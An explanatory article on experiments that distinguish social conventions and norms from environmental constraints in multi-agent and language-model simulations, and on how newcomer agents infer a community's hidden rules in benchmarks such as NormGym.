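| Effect of disposition differing between models | 11% | 4% (not significant) |
| Remaining differences between runs | 81% | 66% |

In the harsh lake, altruistic societies lasted longer if they used larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whatever their disposition. In the rich lake, altruistic societies of smaller models sometimes fished too little and starved. The researchers analysed the two lakes separately, so these results don't show how much scarcity mattered.

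Most of the variation in survival time was between runs with the same model, lake and starting disposition. That alone is not evidence that the runs developed different norms, because survival time measures how well a society managed its fish, and luck can make two societies with the same norm survive for different lengths of time.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the wording of the norms that agents held at the end. Norms were very similar within Claude Sonnet 4 societies and much less so within Llama societies, and models from the same company tended to resemble each other in this respect. Changing the starting disposition in the instructions from altruistic to selfish made little difference compared with changing the model. If a norm persists in both lakes and from both starting dispositions, but changes when the researcher switches to another model, its most likely source is the model's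 training.

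## Which experiments show that a behaviour depends on the other agents?

A behaviour is a convention if agents keep to it because the others do. To test for this, a researcher can remove the other agents' influence, change what the others do, or replace them with agents from another run. A fourth experiment keeps the same agents and changes the world around them. Swapping one language model for another can show where a behaviour came from, but not whether agents keep to it because the others do.

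### Removing the others' influence

The simplest experiment is to train each agent alone in the same world. At the lava, a lone agent learns to take the bridge, just as a population does. On the wide bridge, neither side is better for a lone agent, so agents trained separately should split about evenly between left and right. If each population trained together settled on one side, the agreement must have come from the agents' effects on one another.

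Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran this kind of experiment with people to find out whether hit songs succeed because they are better or because listeners follow one another. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter to show why this question is hard to settle. Eight publishers rejected the first book, but a fan can still argue that it succeeded because it had what readers wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times to see whether the book succeeded every time.

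The researchers did this on a small scale with a music website. Its 14,341 participants, mostly young people in the United States, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. In each of two experiments, the site assigned people at random:

- 20% joined an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs.
- 10% joined each of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

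All eight worlds began with the same songs and zero downloads, so they were like runs of a simulation with different seeds. Each world had about 700 members, and the independent group had about 1,400.

The independent group shows how much the worlds would differ by chance. An average song had 1/48 of the downloads, or about 2.1%. If every download were an independent choice, two groups of 700 people would differ by about 0.6 percentage points on such a song. Salganik and colleagues measured this baseline by splitting the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and comparing the halves. In both experiments, the eight worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did (p < 0.01).

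The two experiments also differed in the strength of the influence. In the first, the site showed the songs in a random order, and members of the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second, the site ranked the songs by downloads, and the chances were almost 50% and 5%. The inequality of the songs' shares was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one song has nearly all the downloads. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, compared with 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the second experiment, but that increase could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

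A hit in one world was not a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody got a reward for choosing the same song as others. Its success was not pure luck either. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Which songs won also depended on who took part. For a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international, and placed them in two worlds and an independent group. Influence had similar effects on inequality, but different songs won. The songs' average ranks correlated at 0.93 between the first two experiments, whose participants were similar, but at only 0.52 between the second and third. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the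 third experiment's two worlds. Comparing eight worlds can't reveal a taste that all the participants share, just as comparing forty runs with one language model can't reveal a taste that all its agents share.

Hiding other people's choices was enough in the music market, because a downloaded song is the same song whatever others choose. On the wide bridge, agents that can't see one another still meet head-on, and getting 6 instead of 10 teaches them to avoid the less common side, so they could still form a convention. The researcher therefore also has to remove the effect on rewards, for example by letting agents pass through one another. Each agent then gets 10 on either side, while the bridge stays as crowded as before.

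The main weakness of this experiment is that removing the other agents can change the task. If a bridge needs most of the population to repair it, a lone agent can't maintain it, so its failure to do so is not evidence of a norm in the rest of the population. An agent alone may also fail to learn behaviour that would be best for it even without the others, as with the poisonous berry that agents avoided only when others punished eating it. A behaviour can also depend on other agents without having an alternative, as when agents take more of a shared resource only because they compete for it.

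### Switching one agent, then everyone else

Another experiment keeps the other agents present but changes their behaviour. The researcher takes a finished run, stops all learning, and overrides one agent's choice while the others carry on, then compares the alternative with the original choice. The researcher then makes all the other agents adopt the alternative and repeats the comparison.

Let s be the settled behaviour, a the alternative, and r(x, y) the reward for doing x when the others do y. A forced behaviour wins in both cases:

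r(s, s) > r(a, s) and r(s, a) > r(a, a).

A convention wins only while the others follow it:

r(s, s) > r(a, s) but r(s, a) < r(a, a).

With the invented payoffs of the lava world, the rewards are as follows.

| Settled behaviour | Others keep to it: agent stays / switches | Others have switched: agent stays / switches |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the bridge over the lava | 10 / −90 | 10 / −90 |
| Keeping left on the wide bridge | 10 / 6 | 6 / 10 |
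| Shirking repairs, without sanctions | 0 / −3 | 10 / 7 |

The shirkers show why the comparison has to be between an agent's two choices while the other agents' behaviour stays the same. When the others repair the bridge, an agent gets 7 by repairing and 10 by shirking, so repairing would not last. A researcher who looked only at the gain from 0 to 7 when all the shirkers start repairing might wrongly conclude that repairing could have replaced shirking.

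Sanctions can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a population repairs its bridge and imposes a penalty of 5 on shirkers. The researcher makes everyone else shirk but forgets to switch off the punishing. The bridge falls, a shirker gets −5, and a lone repairer gets −3. Repairing now wins in both cases and looks forced. If the researcher switches off the punishing too, a shirker gets 0 and a repairer still gets −3, so the old behaviour wins only while others follow and enforce it. The alternative to a norm therefore has to include a change in what agents punish. (When a lone deviator earns less, measuring who zaps it, as in the berry experiments, can show whether punishment explains the loss.)

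A neural network may have no simple setting that produces the alternative behaviour. One solution is to change the rewards temporarily. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) does this in a game of hunting and foraging. Two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid that contains two plants and a stag. An agent earns 1 for stepping on a plant. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each earns 5, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Agents that learned together under these rewards did not settle on hunting in any run, so a seed test would have made foraging look forced by the environment.

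The researchers then trained 40 pairs of agents in a version where plants were worth nothing and stepping on the stag alone earned 0.1. These agents learned to hunt. The researchers put them back in the original game as partners for new agents, which had trained under the original rewards with some examples of hunting to imitate. With a moderate number of examples, the new agents often learned to hunt too, and earned almost as much as two trained hunters. The environment therefore didn't force agents to forage, since hunting earns more than foraging when the partner also hunts. But the training pushed the new agents to imitate the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would keep hunting without that help.

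Researchers can't override people's choices, but they can misreport those choices to other participants. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a music market with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the popularity shown for the songs. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not stay inverted. In a simulation, it is similarly easy to falsify what agents observe about the others. This shows whether agents respond to the others, but not whether responding earns them more.

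The main weakness of switching is that agents may be bad at the alternative because they have never practised it. An agent that has always kept left may handle the right side so clumsily that it earns less there even when everyone else keeps right, which would make keeping left look forced. Extra training after the switch reduces this problem, and if the population stays on the right during that training, that is further evidence of a convention.

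### Pairing agents from different runs

A researcher who has done a seed test already has examples of other behaviours that agents have practised. Cross-play makes use of them by pairing agents from different runs to see whether their behaviours fit together. The results form a matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is the score when an agent from run i joins agents from run j. For four invented runs of the wide bridge, it might look like this:

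| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Run 2** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Run 3** | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| **Run 4** | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how well agents score with partners from their own run. A low score there means the run failed to learn. If the diagonal is high, blocks of high and low scores elsewhere indicate conventions that clash. If the researcher scores only the choice between bridge and lava, every entry is 10. Of the earlier 20 runs, 11 settled on the left and 9 on the right, so 99 of the 190 pairs of different runs would clash. The average score between different runs would be about 7.9, ignoring the occasional swerve.

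Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a traffic game, where ten agents move around a grid and see only what is near them. Each earns 1 for reaching its goal, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. In 20 runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent placed among nine from another run earned less if they drove on the opposite side from it.

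Cross-play can also reveal conventions that the researcher did not think to measure. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Average rewards and the number of symbols in use would look the same in every successful run. But speakers and listeners from different runs did poorly together because they had learned different codes.

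Conventions can also clash when the agents have conflicting interests. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) used a repeated game in which two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Choosing Bach therefore gives a larger total but a less equal split. Some agents learned with LOLA, an algorithm in which each learner takes into account its effect on the other's learning. Separate training runs with LOLA settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

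In a coin-collecting game, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent one of two fairness rules, either to maximise the total reward or to penalise inequality as well. They scored each pairing from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome under either rule. Agents with the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Agents with different rules scored 0.12 one way round and 0.92 when the rules were swapped. Averaging those two scores would give 0.52 and hide that only one of the pairings failed. When players have different roles, the matrix therefore needs a separate entry for each assignment of roles.

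### Finding conventions in a large matrix

With many runs, the blocks are hard to find by eye, especially if the runs are unordered. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) finds them automatically, as a step towards training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Its main method groups policies whose rows of scores are similar. The similarity of two rows is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them after rescaling the scores. If we rescale 6 to 0 and 10 to 1 in the matrix above, the rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the left-keeping runs and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the right-keeping runs. Two left-keeping runs have a similarity of 1, while a left-keeping run and a right-keeping run have a similarity of exp(−4), or about 0.02. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the four runs into two conventions.

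The researcher has to tell the algorithm how many groups to find. Sriraman and colleagues used eight, six and five for their three tasks, based on what they knew of each. An algorithm told to find two groups at the lava would return two, even if they differed only by noise. An earlier version of the paper offers a safeguard. If J(A, B) is the score of policies A and B together, Sriraman and colleagues place the two policies in one convention only if

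J(A, B) ≥ min[J(A, A), J(B, B)] − ε,

and in different conventions only if

J(A, B) ≤ min[J(A, A), J(B, B)] − δ,

where ε is a small tolerance and δ is a larger drop. On the wide bridge, the drop is 4. At the lava there is no drop, so all the policies belong together, whatever the clustering algorithm returns.

The number of runs that reach a convention shows how easily learning finds it, not how good it is. Sriraman and colleagues built a game with four equally rewarding conventions that agents could carry out with one, one, two and six different actions. Most runs found the one with six. If two agents choose randomly among the ten actions until they first succeed, they land on that convention 86% of the time and on each of the one-action conventions only 2% of the time. At that rate, a set of 20 runs would miss a given one-action convention about 62% of the time.

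Low scores between runs can also mean that agents cope badly with any stranger, whether or not their conventions differ. Scores between separate runs with the same convention provide a baseline. Stastny and colleagues found that scores dropped mildly when separately trained agents had the same fairness rule and strongly when their rules differed. Only the extra drop is evidence of a clash between rules. Cross-play also measures only rewards, a limitation that Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge. It would miss a difference in greetings between two populations unless using the wrong greeting lowered rewards.

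### When every pairing scores high

A forced behaviour would produce a matrix with high scores everywhere, but such a matrix has other possible causes. All the runs may have settled on the same convention. Agents may have private habits that don't affect one another. Or they may adapt to their partners, as when an agent on the wide bridge watches which side an oncoming agent takes and moves to match. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short term by exploiting the other, LOLA agents from different runs always cooperated. The environment had not forced them to cooperate, because mutual exploitation is also an equilibrium of that game.

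*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a matrix can be to interpret. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city. Copies of that policy then practised together on a map of another city, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For each of three pairs of cities, the researchers trained with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at several stages of training. Cars did as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. At one stage of the Boston-to-Singapore training, for example, 94.3% reached their goals in both cases.

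Wang and colleagues credit the imitated policy, a shared prior that gave every run the same starting point and kept it close to human driving. The map may also have helped, since it includes the direction of traffic. The cars still seemed to depend on one another, because success rates fell when the researchers replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, which could not react. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars had learned to merge and yield in ways that assumed a response. If so, the five runs shared conventions about giving way, and pairing the runs could not reveal this because their conventions did not differ.

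The main weakness of cross-play is that it can compare only the behaviours that the runs happened to find. If every score is high, the researcher can add an alternative behaviour to the matrix, created by overriding agents or by training some runs without the shared prior.

### Changing the world after the behaviour settles

The last experiment removes the environmental reason for a behaviour and checks whether agents continue it. Suppose the lava cools, and wading across becomes a short cut worth 12 while the bridge is still worth 10. Agents that used the bridge only because of the lava should now start wading, whatever the others do. Adding a second, quicker bridge would also work. The alternative has to be better than the original bridge, because an agent that gets 10 either way has no reason to change.

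A behaviour that the environment once forced can persist as a convention after the constraint is gone. Suppose a boulder blocks the right half of the wide bridge during training, so every agent has to keep left. After the researcher removes the boulder, an agent that switches to the right alone still does worse, because it meets the others head-on. The population can therefore stay on the left indefinitely.

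The main weakness of this experiment is that agents may persist for reasons unrelated to the other agents. They may have stopped learning, or never discover that the world has changed. Many learning agents explore by occasionally acting at random, and do so less as training goes on. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' tasks, the share of random actions fell from 80% to 5%. Suppose an agent must take five steps in the same direction to cross the cooled lava, and a random action is equally likely to be any of four directions. With 80% random actions, the chance of crossing at random is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. With 5%, it is 0.0125⁵, or about 1 in 3 billion. The agent would keep using the bridge almost forever, even if there were no convention.

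Wang and colleagues' driving policies are an example of habit. The policy trained in Boston, where people drive on the right, kept its bias to the right when tested without further training in Singapore, where people drive on the left. In one test, two cars both drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. Because the policy was no longer learning, its persistence doesn't show that driving on the right still worked. Policies trained from scratch in Singapore reached their goals about 99% of the time. However, driving on the wrong side was only part of the Boston policy's problem. It succeeded in 56% of tests in Boston and 42% in Singapore, and mirroring the Singapore map raised the Singapore figure only to 44%.

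Researchers can use newly initialised agents, which have no habits yet, to help separate these explanations. They train some of these agents alone in the changed world and place others among the old agents.

| New agents alone | New agents among the old ones | Likely reason the old agents persist |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the better alternative | Adopt it too | Habit or too little exploration |
| Adopt the alternative or split between the options | Follow the old behaviour | A convention |
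| Follow the old behaviour | Follow the old behaviour | The change did not make the alternative better, or new agents can't find it either |

The last row needs careful interpretation, because the agents that never learned to hunt stags were also new. Giving a few agents experience of the alternative, for example by steering them across the cooled lava several times, shows whether they would choose it once they knew about it. New copies of a language model have the same training as the old ones, so they are not new in the same sense.

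Change may also take time. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a possible process in which many people choose the most popular option while a substantial number choose the better one. Each person who chooses the better option gives others a reason to choose it too, and it may grow from a small minority until it takes the lead. A population that still mostly uses the bridge soon after the lava cools could be at an early stage of this process, so the researcher should record whether the share of waders is rising as well as which route most agents take.

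### Which experiment to run first

Training takes most of the computation for agents that learn by trial and error, so it makes sense to start with experiments on finished runs.

1. **Override one agent, then all the others.** This takes only a few short trials. If the agent loses nothing by switching alone, the others' behaviour is not what holds it in place. If the old behaviour still wins after everyone else has switched, including any punishers, it is probably forced.
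2. **Pair agents from the runs of the seed test.** Twenty runs give 400 pairings, including each run with itself, but none needs new training. Clear blocks of high and low scores are strong evidence of conventions, while high scores everywhere call for further experiments.
3. **Train agents without influence.** A lone agent needs less computing than a population, but it has to learn from the beginning. Several are necessary to see whether they agree without affecting one another.
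4. **Change the world and train new agents in it.** This requires training agents alone and among the old population, and sometimes repeating both with more exploration.

The experiments go in a different order for language-model agents, which need no new training. The researcher can start by asking many separate copies to choose with empty memories, shuffling the options for each copy, because this takes little compute. Runs of the same model share an identical underlying model, so cross-play between them means moving an agent's memory from one population to another.

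## Can a newcomer tell a norm from a physical constraint?

An agent that joins a society can't rerun the simulation, remove other agents or make a hazard such as lava harmless, as a researcher can. It sees only one history, and has to learn what it may do before it makes a serious mistake.

Suppose a newcomer arrives in the invented lava world and finds a square of white paint on the shortest path to the food. The residents penalise anyone who steps on it. They all walk around both the paint and the lava, so a map of where they have been has two gaps that look alike.

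Seeing a violation would help. If an agent steps on the paint and walks on, the newcomer learns that the paint is not a wall. The paint could still be a physical hazard like lava, which agents can wade through for a penalty of 100. To tell the difference, the newcomer needs to see what causes any penalty. Lava burns an agent even when it is alone, whereas stepping on the paint carries no penalty unless another agent notices and responds.

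Both of these clues depend on somebody breaking the rule. If everyone complies, the newcomer can still ask whether self-interest explains the residents' behaviour. An agent that wants food and no burns would keep out of the lava even without a rule, but it would have no reason of its own to avoid paint.

### Detours that self-interest does not explain

Many methods identify norms by detecting a violation and then examining what the offender did. As Oren and Meneguzzi point out in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), this is difficult or impossible when nearly everyone complies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews work on norm identification, includes detecting prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions.

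Oren and Meneguzzi's observer learns from compliant agents instead. It infers an agent's goal from its actions, then uses a planner to list the other ways of reaching that goal. It treats anything that appears in these alternatives but that agents never do as a possible prohibition, and anything they always do as a possible obligation. In their example, a rule forbids travellers to pass through London. An observer who knows that travellers could fly from Aberdeen to Paris through London, but only sees them take other routes, can begin to suspect the rule.

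To tell a norm from a physical constraint, a newcomer must already know the physical world. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents know which roads exist and which are full of potholes, but not where the police enforce a speed limit. Even with that knowledge, the basic version of their algorithm treats every feasible alternative as a possible prohibition, however unattractive it is, so it would list wading through the lava as well as stepping on the paint.

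Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan's method, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, takes account of how attractive each alternative was. The learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards while following a shared set of rules, and it has a list of candidate rules. For each one, it does the following:

1. It starts with a low probability that the rule is in force, which is 5% in the experiments.
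2. It plans on behalf of an agent it is watching, and calculates the value Q(a) of each available action a, both with the rule and without it. Breaking a rule that is in force lowers an action's value.
3. It converts the values into probabilities, on the assumption that agents usually but not always choose the better action: P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), where the sum runs over all the available actions.
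4. It compares these predictions with what the agent did, and updates the probability of the rule by Bayes' theorem.

Once a rule's probability reaches 95%, the learner obeys it.

We can follow one update at the paint. Suppose that the direct path to the food is worth 10 and the detour is worth 8, because it takes longer. If there is no rule, an agent takes the detour with a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰), or 12%. Suppose also that an agent that accepts a rule against the paint counts breaking it as a loss of 5. The direct path is then worth 5 to it, and the probability of a detour is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%. After the newcomer sees one detour, the probability of the rule is

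(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 0.30.

A second detour raises the probability to 77% and a third to 96%, so the newcomer starts to obey. If the newcomer then sees an agent walk straight across the paint, the probability falls to 59%.

At the lava, the direct path is worth 10 − 100 = −90 and the detour is again worth 8. An agent takes the detour almost every time, whether or not there is a rule, so the detour is not evidence of a rule.

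| | Chance of a detour without a rule | Chance of a detour with a rule | Probability of a rule after one detour | After three detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 12% | 95% | 30% | 96% |
| Lava | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5% | 5% |

The newcomer can tell that avoiding lava isn't a norm only because it knows that lava burns. If it thought the lava was harmless red ground, it would value the direct path at 10, and three detours would convince it that the society has a rule against stepping on red. The method detects behaviour that the learner's model of the world can't explain, whether because the model is missing a rule or because it is wrong in some other way.

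### Learning real rules and imaginary ones

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a world where agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Another rule required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A learner watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate rules. They ran the experiment 13 times, without sanctions.

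The learner acquired most of the five rules within the 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error, like those in the berry fields, need millions. Its main failure was the rule that farmers must pay their cleaner, in which it had only about 40% confidence at the end. A farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often didn't manage it, so the learner tended to conclude that no such rule existed.

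The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It had accepted roughly four real rules and nine others. Watching for longer had made it less selective. A quarter of the way through, it had found 25% of the real rules, and 47% of the rules it accepted were real.

Some of the extra rules are harmless. If cleaners must clean a river that is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean one that is more than 40% dirty, so a learner that accepts both has made no practical mistake. The method assesses each candidate separately, so it can't detect that one rule already explains the evidence for another.

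Other extra rules did come from confusing norms with the environment. For example, the learner inferred a nonexistent rule that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners cleaned the river so regularly that it seldom got that dirty, and the learner mistook the rarity of that situation for a sign that agents were avoiding it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

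Mistakes like this can become self-fulfilling. In another experiment, three learners started with no established rules and tried out rules they thought might be in force. Each learner treated the others' compliance as evidence of a rule, and the group converged on shared rules. The most common included the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty and a ban on moving while facing east. A newcomer to such a group would be right to infer the river ban, even if it began as a misreading of the environment.

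Rules passed to later generations more reliably when newcomers could see them in action more often. When new agents gradually replaced old ones, a prohibition on overharvesting survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. Obligations tied to a role often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from.

### Methods that infer constraints of any kind

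Engineers have a similar problem when they know what a robot should achieve but can't list everything it must avoid. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the missing constraints from experts' behaviour as they do the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the approach that Scobee and Sastry developed in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as one of the most studied for worlds without randomness.

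They assume that an expert takes a route ξ, with total reward R(ξ), with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that the constraints allow. Ruling out a route that no expert took makes Z smaller, so the observed routes become more probable. The algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that removes the most probability from unused routes, and stops when another one would barely improve the fit.

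With the invented numbers for the paint, three detours in a row have a probability of 0.12³, or about 0.2%, if the direct path is open. If a constraint closes that path, the probability is 100%, since the detour is the only route left. The algorithm would therefore add the constraint. It would not add one for lava if its model already included the heat, since experts would almost never cross the lava even without a constraint.

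Scobee and Sastry first recorded how volunteers crossed an empty floor, then had 16 of them cross it with an obstacle in the way. Their algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but also inferred three constraints that did not exist. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and no agent would have made that move anyway. A newcomer that learns only from behaviour would likewise miss a norm against something that nobody wants to do.

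Scobee and Sastry's approach doesn't separate physical limits from social ones. They define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Mathematically, both constraints are sets of forbidden combinations of states and actions.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to robots with continuous movements, using a neural network to represent the constraints. The paper introduces it with an example that also involves a bridge. An expert takes the longer of two routes because a lion is sitting on the bridge of the shorter one. The learner's simulator has no lion, so the learner can conclude from the detour only that "for some unknown reason" it must avoid that bridge. A sign forbidding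 people to cross would have produced the same detour and the same conclusion.

Scobee and Sastry's method also discards the evidence that would best distinguish a norm from a physical constraint, because it requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one agent walks across the paint unharmed, the newcomer learns that the square is physically safe. If the residents then penalize that agent, the newcomer learns that there is a norm against crossing it. The algorithm would instead rule out any constraint on the square once an agent had crossed it.

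A robot that only has to stay out of trouble has little need to tell norms from physical constraints, since it should avoid lions and forbidden bridges alike. The difference matters when the robot moves somewhere else. Anwar and colleagues showed that constraints learned from one simulated robot could guide others with different bodies or goals, and they give a speed limit for all vehicles as an example of an environmental constraint. But the next society may have no rule about paint, even though its lava is just as dangerous. Some norms also apply only to certain members, such as the cleaners by the river. An agent that can't tell norms from physical constraints will also refuse to cross the paint in an emergency, when crossing would be worth the penalty.

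### How NormGym tests newcomers

In *NormGym*, the newcomer has to learn a community's hidden norm while doing its own tasks. A rule counts as a norm only if visible sanctions uphold it, rather than physical barriers or the task itself. An agent can always make a forbidden move, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks it for one step.

The tests use 50 arbitrary norms in four families.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
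|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step to the right of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

There are 10 layouts, including a café, a bank and a library, each with 6 to 10 agents. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where it can see every agent's moves and every red cross. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer has sanctions to learn from. After each step, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm.

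The researchers then freeze the final guess and test it in six new episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in a layout the newcomer has not seen. In each episode, the newcomer must reach a target, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. It achieves joint success if it does both without any violations.

The researchers arrange every test so that the shortest path breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer's seat is next to it. A planner that took the shortest path without knowing the norm completed every task but had a joint success of zero.

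| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Best trial-and-error learner | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
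| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm, not obeying it. Fifty people each tried two norms from a selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The table reports only the best human result, which shows that the tests are solvable but not how well people do on average.

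The trial-and-error learners had a million steps of practice with each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of these learners completed every task in the café but achieved joint success in only 6.7% of episodes. With the penalties, it spent more than half of its steps waiting, which is a safe policy for an agent that has learned it can be penalised but not which actions are penalised.

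### Learning from one's own punishments

The language models' guesses improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they went on breaking the norm. People said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

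In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty. By the calculation in the paint example, a handful of these would have been enough to reject the rule. The model dropped the rule only after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

Like the learner by the river, the models accepted imaginary rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in either the norm or the instructions. In one case, the model described the shape of a queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas. The joint success score penalises such additions only if they lead to a violation or stop the agent from finishing.

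Training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms in each family raised its accuracy at judging whether a move broke a norm from 53% to 80% when it was tested on other norms. Training helped only a little in the full test, where the best method raised joint success from zero to 13.7% and the model still barely revised its guesses after watching other agents.

### Who imposes the penalty in NormGym?

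The design prevents the café's layout from explaining which door agents use. The same café can have a norm that everyone leaves by the left door, by the bottom door or by the right door. The forbidden doors also open, and are often the quickest way out.

However, the program imposes the penalty, not another agent. It checks each move against the norm, draws the red cross and subtracts 20 points, as much as the newcomer can earn by completing both parts of its task. The other agents follow scripts, and those that know the norm never consider a forbidden move. The penalty works like the programmer's fine for shirking repairs to the bridge. In Vinitsky and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the learning agents themselves decided whether to sanction others, and the shared record of sanctions resembled gossip. The penalty would have disappeared if those agents had stopped zapping one another.

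In NormGym, a newcomer that tried to find out who was responsible for the penalty could get it wrong. If it left by the forbidden door when nobody else was near and lost 20 points, it might reasonably conclude that the door was a physical hazard. The models didn't have to work this out, because they were told in their instructions that a social norm might apply and that a red cross meant somebody had violated it. The scores therefore measure how well models learn what a norm requires once they know there may be one, not whether they can tell a norm from a hazard.

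A direct test would leave out these hints and include both kinds of danger. An agent would lose 20 points every time it stepped on some squares, but on others it would lose them only if another agent saw it and chose to respond. The newcomer would then have to cross the same area with no other agent watching. If it had understood the difference, it would avoid only the squares that always carry the penalty.

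The designers of NormGym also chose its norms and fixed them from the beginning, so the norms don't emerge from the agents' behaviour. The results therefore don't show whether a model joining as a newcomer could recognise a convention that is forming or changing.

### Copying everything the residents do

In *Reading the Room* (2026), by Wynn, Satija and colleagues, the penalty for breaking a norm depends on the other agents. A newcomer joins two agents that are discussing difficult exam questions. These two share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer that breaks the norm gets the reply "No response" and loses only the other two agents' help, although the researchers scripted this refusal.

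Newcomers that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a strong model. They did better with an added component that inferred what the community wanted and edited their answers to fit. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual residents quirks that nobody enforced, such as including the word "velmish". The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm better copied more. Components designed to attend to refusals reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

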